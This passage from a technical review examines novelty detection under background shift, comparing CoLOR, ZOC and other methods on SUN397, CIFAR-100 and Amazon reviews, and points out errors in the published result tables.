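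It is unclear why ZOC did so much worse on SUN397. Class names such as "shopping" may describe the known photographs badly. For a photograph of a bakery, the text model may suggest "bread", which fits the picture better than the class name and would raise the novelty score of a familiar input. ZOC classified only about 60% of the known SUN397 photographs correctly, against roughly 80% or more of the known CIFAR-100 images, which supports this explanation. Performance also varied with the novel class. On CIFAR-100, ZOC's AUPRC was 0.96 for streetcars but 0.32 for butterflies, where the known classes included flowers and birds.

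Results like these also depend on the network's earlier training data. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that nobody can select classes that are certain to be new to CLIP, because its training data are not public. Those data almost certainly include captioned pictures of mountains. The ImageNet-trained ResNet50 has a similar problem, although they chose SUN397 partly because they regard its categories as completely different from ImageNet's. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include bakeries, bookshops, alps and volcanoes, so ResNet50 had already learned to recognise some of the supposed novelties and some of the subtypes whose proportions changed.

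How much this matters depends on the use. A company that sorts photographs can reasonably benefit from CLIP's pretraining on mountains, because "novel" only means outside the company's own categories. A hospital cannot count on pretraining to have covered a new disease. Experiments with mountains may therefore overstate how well pretrained features will separate something that nobody had photographed or described before.

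### Training the classifier and the detector together

CoLOR's classification heads and novelty heads share their features, and Chaudhari and colleagues expected joint training to improve both tasks. They compared the full model with novelty heads trained alone, using shifted SUN397 photographs. With ResNet50, joint training raised AUPRC from 0.80 to 0.91. The gain was about 0.15 each for water scenes and mountains, but only 0.02 for forests. With CLIP, AUPRC fell from 0.97 to 0.95, a difference within the variation between runs.

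Joint training also improved classification on the ResNet50 features. A classifier trained alone got 72% of the known target photographs right. Adding a domain discriminator raised this to 75%, and CoLOR's novelty heads raised it to 83%. With CLIP, accuracy was 97% or 98% in all three cases.

A plausible reason is that the class labels make the network less likely to treat bakeries as a separate group. Training on classification favours features that bakeries share with bookshops, which makes it harder for a novelty head to flag the bakeries alone. Training the novelty heads also exposes the network's shared features to unlabelled target photographs, which are not used to train an ordinary classifier. Chaudhari and colleagues say that the effect on classification still lacks a theoretical explanation. CLIP's features may already have the useful properties, in which case joint training would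 add little.

The gains were less consistent elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, joint training raised CoLOR's average AUPRC over five novel classes from 0.62 to 0.69 and the discriminator's from 0.58 to 0.62, but barely changed the averages for uPU and nnPU. CoLOR's improvement came mostly from two classes, babies and men, and its result for dolphins fell slightly. On the Amazon reviews, CoLOR's AUPRC rose from 0.36 to 0.39 and uPU's from 0.25 to 0.31, while the discriminator's rose by only 0.01. CoLOR improved on all five review categories, but on each by less than the variation between runs.

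### Training features to ignore the surroundings

Joint training influences the features only indirectly. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Ranganath (2023) instead specify what the network should ignore. They call this the nuisance, a property that varies between images but has nothing to do with the task.

Their method targets missed novel inputs rather than false alarms. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. A classifier can learn to rely on the water instead of the bird. It may then label a boat on a lake "waterbird" with such high confidence that the detector misses the novel input. Zhang and Ranganath found that confidence scores became worse at detecting such inputs as the link between bird and background grew stronger, and sometimes did no better than chance.

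The first part of their remedy gives each training image the weight

weight = p(label) / p(label | nuisance)

If the two kinds of bird are equally common and 90% of each appear over their usual background, a waterbird over water gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a landbird over water gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. After weighting, a water background is equally likely with either bird, so it no longer helps a classifier tell them apart.

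That is enough for scores based on the classifier's output. For scores based on features, Zhang and Ranganath also penalise any information about the nuisance z that remains in the features r and the label y together. They measure it as

I(z; r, y) = average of log [p(z | r, y) / p(z)]

This is zero when r and y don't help predict the background. A second model learns to predict the background from r and y, and training penalizes the main network when the second model succeeds.

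The penalty has to apply to the weighted data. In the original data, the background predicts the bird 90% of the time, so removing all information about the background from the features would also remove much of what identifies the bird. This is a concrete case of the objection about lost information, and it may explain why several older methods for coping with new environments did not help in this test.

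On Waterbirds with a moderate link between bird and background, weighting raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.87, while the older methods stayed between 0.81 and 0.83. The penalty usually helped feature-based scores, with exceptions on coloured digits and in one test on faces. Weighting did not harm confidence-based detection of novel images with unfamiliar surroundings, even though it leads the model to ignore the background.

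The method requires someone to specify the nuisance in advance, but not always to label it. On Waterbirds, using the outer border of each image as a stand-in for the background worked about as well as using labels. The penalty takes a lot of computation because the second model has to be trained again after every training step. Even with the penalty, some information about the background remained in the features.

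The weighting does not work for bakeries and bookshops. It relies on both kinds of bird sometimes appearing over water, but a bakery is always a shopping place, so there are no bakeries among the workplaces to weight more heavily. One could still penalise features that reveal the subtype within a class. This would bring the features closer to the ideal described at the start of this section, but it would require subtype labels or a good substitute. If the labels existed, one could also use the label-shift corrections described earlier.

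### Fine-tuned and frozen text features

With text, the usual choice is between fine-tuning a pretrained language model on the task and freezing it and training only a small classifier on its features. Fine-tuning tends to remove variation that the task doesn't need. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) found that, as accuracy on the known classes rose during training, the detector gradually lost its ability to detect text that differed in style but not in meaning.

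The paper also tested whether simple properties, such as a sentence's length or whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, could still be recovered from the features. They became harder to recover as detection declined. The paper treats this as damage, and found it hard to prevent by limiting how far the features could change. For a novelty detector under background shift, some of this loss is useful, since a familiar kind of review in an unfamiliar style should not raise an alarm. The risk is that a new topic might differ from the known ones in exactly the features that fine-tuning removed.

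However, fine-tuning does not always make a model ignore the right things. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) studies the detection of AI-written text from language models absent from the detector's training data. A new model's output is much like an unseen subtype of the known class "AI text", although the task is not novelty detection. A simple classifier on frozen features, trained on about 25 examples per class, scored 0.89 on unseen models, while full fine-tuning on roughly 30,000 examples scored 0.83.

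The frozen features succeeded here largely because they captured how typical each text was according to the language model. Matching human and AI texts on typicality lowered performance on unseen models from 0.85 to 0.58, though it stayed at 0.99 on familiar ones. The features worked on a new subtype only when typicality still separated the classes.

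## What the image and text experiments show

Chaudhari and colleagues compared CoLOR with other methods in three tests, two on images and one on text. In each test they withheld one category from a labelled collection to serve as the novel class, then divided the remaining data so that the mix of subtypes differed between source and target. Each subtype looks the same in the source and the target, so any harm comes from the change in proportions. The studies of corrupted images and unfamiliar writing styles described earlier could not isolate that effect.

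### How the tests work

| | SUN397 scenes | CIFAR-100 images | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | Indoor places, such as shopping places and workplaces | Aquatic mammals, flowers, fishes and birds | Five of six product categories |
| What shifts | The mix of eight subtypes in each class | The mix of five subtypes in each class | The mix of positive and negative reviews |
| Novel class | One of three groups of natural outdoor scenes | Babies, men, butterflies, rockets or streetcars | The sixth product category |
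| Average novel share | 7% | 7% | 16% |
| Runs | 15 | 25 | 30 |
| Network | Pretrained ResNet50 with new final layers | ResNet18 trained from scratch | Frozen RoBERTa with new final layers |

Each novel class had five runs, and each run used a different random seed and a different shift.

The tests differ greatly in difficulty. On SUN397 the detector has to tell outdoor scenes from indoor ones, and its pretrained features already describe photographs well. On CIFAR-100 it has to learn from tiny images without pretraining. It has at most 10,000 training images of known classes, divided between source and target. The Amazon test has at most 5,000 training reviews of known products, and some reviews are hard to assign to a category even for an oracle trained on the true labels.

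Sentiment also differs from the image subtypes because it isn't tied to one class. A bakery is always a shopping place, but an angry review can be about any product, including one from the novel category. If angry reviews become more common and a detector learns to flag anger, it will raise false alarms on angry software reviews. It will also catch some angry guitar reviews, but because they are angry, not because they belong to the novel category.

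All three tests compared CoLOR with the domain discriminator, uPU, nnPU, BODA, PULSE, CAC and ARPL. ARPL is a source-only method whose novelty score here depends on the classifier's largest raw output. Chaudhari and colleagues gave the discriminator, uPU and nnPU classification heads like CoLOR's so that they could also classify the known inputs. With pretrained features, uPU's error estimate never fell below zero. The correction that distinguishes nnPU from uPU therefore never applied, and the two methods gave identical results on SUN397 and Amazon.

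### The cost of the shift on scene photographs

In the control for the SUN397 test, Chaudhari and colleagues did not change the mix of indoor subtypes. The table gives each method's average with the ResNet50 features, first without the shift and then with it.

| Method | AUROC | AUPRC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLOR | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.91 | 0.92 → 0.81 |
| ANNA | 0.95 → 0.93 | 0.90 → 0.73 | 0.82 → 0.60 |
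| Domain discriminator | 1.00 → 0.91 | 1.00 → 0.54 | 0.86 → 0.68 |
| uPU | 0.99 → 0.76 | 0.94 → 0.21 | 0.72 → 0.40 |
| BODA | 0.87 → 0.86 | 0.44 → 0.45 | 0.67 → 0.55 |
| CAC | 0.88 → 0.80 | 0.29 → 0.18 | 0.84 → 0.68 |
| ARPL | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.20 → 0.12 | 0.80 → 0.60 |
| PULSE | 0.82 → 0.73 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.78 → 0.65 |
| SHOT | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 0.18 → 0.22 |

The discriminator shows the effect of the shift most clearly. Without the shift, it found the outdoor scenes almost perfectly, so its features and training were good enough for the task. Changing the mix of familiar scenes cut its AUPRC nearly in half and lowered its AUROC to 0.91. In a target of 1,000 photographs with 70 novel ones, that AUROC means that, on average, 84 indoor photographs rank above a given outdoor one, compared with fewer than five without the shift. Under the shift, the average is 19 for CoLOR, 65 for ANNA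 and 223 for uPU.

The damage also varied a great deal. The standard deviation of the discriminator's AUPRC was 0.00 without the shift and 0.22 with it. The average AUPRC under shift was 0.73 for forests and fields but only 0.40 for mountains, hills and deserts. A team that tested only one shift and one novel class could easily conclude that the discriminator copes well, or that it hardly works.

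CoLOR had no advantage in the control, where the discriminator's AUPRC was slightly higher. CoNoC showed the same pattern on patient records. Using the constrained rule when no shift occurs seems to lower AUPRC only slightly, at least on these photographs.

Source-only methods also performed worse, although a change in the mix can in principle help them as easily as harm them. They probably did worse because of how Chaudhari and colleagues made the shift. They divided a fixed pool of known photographs between source and target, so if most of the bakeries went to the target, few remained in the source. The target was therefore rich in the subtypes that the source-only methods had seen least. Real shifts need not follow this pattern, so CAC and ARPL may lose less in a typical deployment than they did here.

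Chaudhari and colleagues' conclusion that background shift significantly harms every method that trains on the source data is a little too broad. BODA detected novel scenes about as well with the shift as without it, and SHOT's scores rose, though they varied so much between runs that the gain may be due to chance. Neither result is a reason to use the method, because BODA was mediocre in both conditions and SHOT was worse.

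OSCR also reflects errors in classifying known photographs. CoLOR's AUROC fell by only 0.02, but its OSCR fell by 0.11, so most of the loss must come from putting known photographs in the wrong class. ARPL's accuracy on the known classes also fell, from 91% to 75%, and ANNA's fell from 87% to 65%. A better novelty detector would not fix these errors, because the classifier has seen too few bakeries to recognise them as shops.

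### Smaller losses on small images, and no control for the reviews

The shift hurt performance much less on CIFAR-100. The discriminator's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.70, uPU's from 0.73 to 0.67 and CoLOR's from 0.80 to 0.77. ARPL's and PULSE's each fell by 0.01, and CAC's did not fall. If the 25 runs are treated as independent, the discriminator's drop is about twice its standard error, and CoLOR's is about one and a half times its own. The effect is probably real, but this test alone is not enough to establish it.

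AUPRC is misleading for comparing the control with the shifted test. CoLOR's AUPRC rose from 0.29 in the control to 0.33 under the shift, and those of ARPL, CAC and PULSE also rose, probably because the novel share was 5% in the control and 7% in the shifted test. That difference alone could have raised CoLOR's AUPRC to as much as 0.37 with no change in its ranking.

The losses may be small because the detectors performed less well to begin with. Even without a shift, the discriminator ranked a known image above a novel one about a quarter of the time. Chaudhari and colleagues also describe the shift as more pronounced on SUN397 than on the other collections. CoLOR's AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.08 when the novel class was babies, men or butterflies, and rose slightly for rockets and streetcars. A change in the mix of animals and flowers may do more harm when the novel class is also a living thing,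 but five classes are too few to confirm this.

The Amazon reviews experiment has no results without a shift, so CoLOR's AUROC of 0.79 could reflect the change in sentiment, the overlap between product categories, the frozen features or some combination of these. The results allow a comparison of methods under the shift, but not an estimate of how much the shift lowered AUROC.

### How the methods compare

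The next table gives average AUPRC under shift, with the standard deviation over runs. The number in brackets is how many runs the method won.

| Method | SUN397, 15 runs | CIFAR-100, 25 runs | Amazon, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLOR | 0.91 ± 0.09 (14) | 0.33 ± 0.14 (15) | 0.54 ± 0.18 (21) |
| Domain discriminator | 0.54 ± 0.22 (1) | 0.24 ± 0.13 (2) | 0.43 ± 0.18 (0) |
| uPU | 0.21 ± 0.22 (0) | 0.18 ± 0.12 (1) | 0.51 ± 0.17 (7) |
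| nnPU | 0.21 ± 0.22 (0) | 0.20 ± 0.16 (2) | 0.51 ± 0.17 (same 7) |
| BODA | 0.45 ± 0.11 (0) | 0.09 ± 0.03 (0) | 0.28 ± 0.21 (1) |
| CAC | 0.18 ± 0.07 (0) | 0.15 ± 0.05 (1) | 0.30 ± 0.16 (1) |
| ARPL | 0.12 ± 0.07 (0) | 0.18 ± 0.07 (4) | 0.27 ± 0.13 (0) |
| PULSE | 0.15 ± 0.05 (0) | 0.17 ± 0.05 (0) | 0.21 ± 0.13 (0) |
| Random guessing | about 0.07 | about 0.07 | about 0.16 |

On SUN397, CoLOR won 14 of the 15 runs and averaged 0.37 higher than the discriminator. ANNA scored 0.73 ± 0.16, higher than any of CoLOR's rivals in this table but still 0.18 below CoLOR.

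On CIFAR-100, CoLOR had the highest AUPRC in 15 of 25 runs, but all the methods in the table did poorly. CoLOR's AUROC of 0.77 means that in a target of 1,000 images with 70 novel ones, about 214 known images would on average rank above a given novel one. ZOC, which uses a pretrained CLIP model, did far better on these images in the comparison of representations.

On CIFAR-100, ARPL, which never sees the target data, had an AUROC of 0.76 against CoLOR's 0.77 and beat every adaptive method except CoLOR. This is hard to reconcile with the statement by Chaudhari and colleagues that adaptive methods do significantly better on the image collections overall, although it is true of SUN397. Access to target data helped on CIFAR-100 mainly at the top of the ranking, as shown by CoLOR's AUPRC, which was well above ARPL's 0.18.

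CoLOR's lead over uPU on the Amazon data is probably real but small. The standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.18 are large relative to the lead, but much of that spread comes from differences between product categories, which affect all the methods alike. CoLOR, for example, averaged 0.76 when musical instruments were novel and 0.35 when luxury beauty products were. In comparisons on the same category and shift, CoLOR won 21 runs to uPU's seven.

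CoLOR's lead also varied by product category. For luxury beauty products, uPU had a slightly higher AUPRC, at 0.37. CAC had a better AUROC than CoLOR for industrial and scientific products (0.74 against 0.68), as did PULSE for Prime Pantry groceries (0.75 against 0.72). CoLOR still had the higher AUPRC in both of these categories, so its advantage was again concentrated at the top of the list.

CoLOR had the best average AUPRC in the table in all three tests, and this consistency is better evidence for it than the size of its lead in any one of them. No other method was consistently second. The discriminator was far ahead of uPU on SUN397 but clearly behind it on Amazon. BODA did fairly well on SUN397 but was almost at chance on CIFAR-100.

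CoLOR has less of an advantage on OSCR, which also measures how well known inputs are classified. It led clearly on SUN397, scoring 0.81 against 0.68 for both the discriminator and CAC. On Amazon it tied with BODA and ARPL at 0.56. On CIFAR-100 it scored 0.59, behind PULSE at 0.62, ARPL at 0.61 and BODA at 0.60.

BODA's OSCR on CIFAR-100 is higher than its AUROC of 0.57. An image adds to OSCR only if the model both ranks and classifies it correctly, so OSCR cannot exceed AUROC when both are computed from the same score. BODA's OSCR must therefore come from a different score, presumably the confidence of its known-class outputs, so it is not evidence that BODA's "unknown" output works.

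### When the novel class is rare

Chaudhari and colleagues also varied the proportion of novel examples in the SUN397 target data. CoLOR's advantage was largest when this proportion was below 20%, and the other methods rapidly caught up above 30%.

The way a discriminator learns partly explains this. In the earlier example, with mountains at 5% of the target, marking the bakeries improved the training objective about 15 times as much as marking the mountains. With mountains at 30%, marking the bakeries improves it less than twice as much, and at 42% the two are equal. A common novel class can therefore influence what the discriminator learns about as much as the shift does, which makes a constrained rule less necessary.

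The metric, AUPRC, accounts for another part. Suppose one detector ranks 5% of the known photographs above every novel one, and another ranks only 1% above them. When 7% of all the photographs are novel, the detectors' AUPRCs are 0.39 and 0.72. When 30% are novel, they are 0.74 and 0.91. The gap shrinks from 0.33 to 0.18 although neither detector has changed.

The Amazon results provide a rough check on real data. Chaudhari and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on the Amazon reviews to study joint training, in which the novel share for three product categories was about half that in the main test.

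| Novel category | Novel share | CoLOR, AUPRC | uPU, AUPRC | CoLOR's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 32% | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Musical instruments | 16% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Industrial and scientific | 22% | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Industrial and scientific | 12% | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Digital music | 11% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Digital music | 5% | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

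CoLOR's lead grew in all three categories as the novel class became rarer. Each average comes from only a few runs, so any single row is weak evidence. The two sets of experiments still seem comparable, because CoLOR's scores for software and luxury beauty products, whose shares were nearly the same in both sets, differed by no more than 0.01.

A larger share of novel images can also improve the detector's ranking. When men were the novel class on CIFAR-100, CoLOR's AUPRC was 0.20 at a share of 7%, and 0.79 in the joint-training experiments, where the share was about 23%. Even if the ranking is no better, that increase in the share multiplies the odds that a flagged image is novel by about four at any threshold, which could have raised the AUPRC to 0.50 at most. The rest of the gain must come from a better ranking, perhaps because the detector had more novel images to learn from, although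 other details of the two experiments may have differed.

When novel examples made up less than 1% of the target data, all the competing methods failed. Tests in which the novel share averages 7% or 16% are more realistic than benchmarks in which it is half. But neither these experiments nor the error bound discussed earlier, which is weakest for rare classes, gives much reason for confidence that the methods would work for a hospital looking for ten unusual patients among 10,000.

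### False alarms at CoLOR's own threshold

Chaudhari and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate on known target data for any method, but readers can calculate a lower limit for CoLOR from the results for individual heads on SUN397.

In the five runs on water, ice and snow described earlier, the selected heads flagged 8% to 18% of the target, and about 6% of the target was novel. Even if every novel photograph was among the flags, the share of known photographs flagged is at least

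(share of target flagged − α) / (1 − α)

With 18% flagged, the false-alarm rate is 12/94, or about 13%. With 8% flagged, it is about 2%. The average over the five runs is 8.5%. The true rate is higher if the head missed any novel photographs.

Yet each of these heads met the 1% cap on source flags. If the same cap held in the target, 1,000 target photographs would produce at most about nine false alarms. Instead, the average would be at least 80, even in the test where CoLOR did best.

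An operator could look for a stricter threshold by labelling a sample of the highest-scoring photographs. There is no comparable figure for the discriminator, so it is unclear how much CoLOR reduces false alarms when each method uses its natural threshold.

### How much weight the results can bear

The tests cover 14 novel classes: three groups of scenes, five kinds of image and six product categories. Each class is used in five runs, so the 70 runs are not 70 independent trials. The scene collection, which has the most impressive results, also has the easiest novel classes, since a forest differs from a shop in light, colour and texture. A harder test would withhold an indoor category, such as hospitals or schools, and see whether CoLOR could find it among a shifting mix of shops and offices. The CIFAR-100 results suggest that the choice of novel class matters, because CoLOR's AUPRC was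 0.44 for streetcars but only about 0.20 for men and butterflies.

Creating the shift by resampling gives a clean comparison with the control and matches the definition of background shift in subtypes. But it also makes support overlap easier to satisfy than it may be in practice, where subtypes may change in appearance as well as number, and new ones may arrive, like the florists in the earlier example.

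Chaudhari and colleagues were also testing their own method, CoLOR. They kept the cap at 1% throughout and used fixed training settings for each method and dataset, which limits the room for favourable tuning. CoLOR has one setting that most rivals lack, the learning rate for its multipliers, which they calibrated separately for CIFAR-100 and Amazon. This is normal practice, but people usually know how to get good results from a method they designed and may be less skilled with its competitors.

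The published tables contain several errors. Three affect how one would read the main results:

- The overview of the experiments swaps two novel shares, giving 16% for CIFAR-100 and 7% for Amazon. The detailed results have them the other way round, and the six Amazon shares listed there do average 16%. With the wrong shares, CoLOR's 0.54 on Amazon looks far more impressive than it is, and its 0.33 on CIFAR-100 looks worse.
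- The summary of SUN397 with and without the shift mixes ResNet50 and CLIP results in the column without it. BODA's AUPRC appears to rise from 0.24 to 0.45 under shift, but the 0.24 belongs to CLIP. The discriminator's OSCR appears to fall from 0.99, when the ResNet50 figure is 0.86.
- In the same column, SHOT's three scores are identical to ARPL's. SHOT therefore appears to lose 0.13 in AUROC under shift, whereas its detailed results show a gain of 0.10.

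A fourth error is in the joint-training study, where the accuracies listed for CoLOR with ResNet50 repeat the AUPRC values of a different model. None of these mistakes changes the ranking of the methods under shift, and CoLOR's averages in the main comparison agree with its results for the separate novel classes on all three datasets. Still, the detailed tables are a more reliable source for how much the shift lowers performance.

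There is little evidence from outside this group. The CoNoC results on patients and cells agree, with smaller gains, but Wald and Saria are also two of the three people behind CoLOR. *Open-Set Learning Under Covariate Shift* addresses the same combination of unseen classes and a changing distribution of seen ones. It proposes its own framework, so it supports the view that the problem deserves attention but doesn't confirm how CoLOR performs. The three tests do not appear to have been independently replicated yet, though this would be fairly easy to attempt because SUN397, CIFAR-100 and the Amazon reviews are all public.
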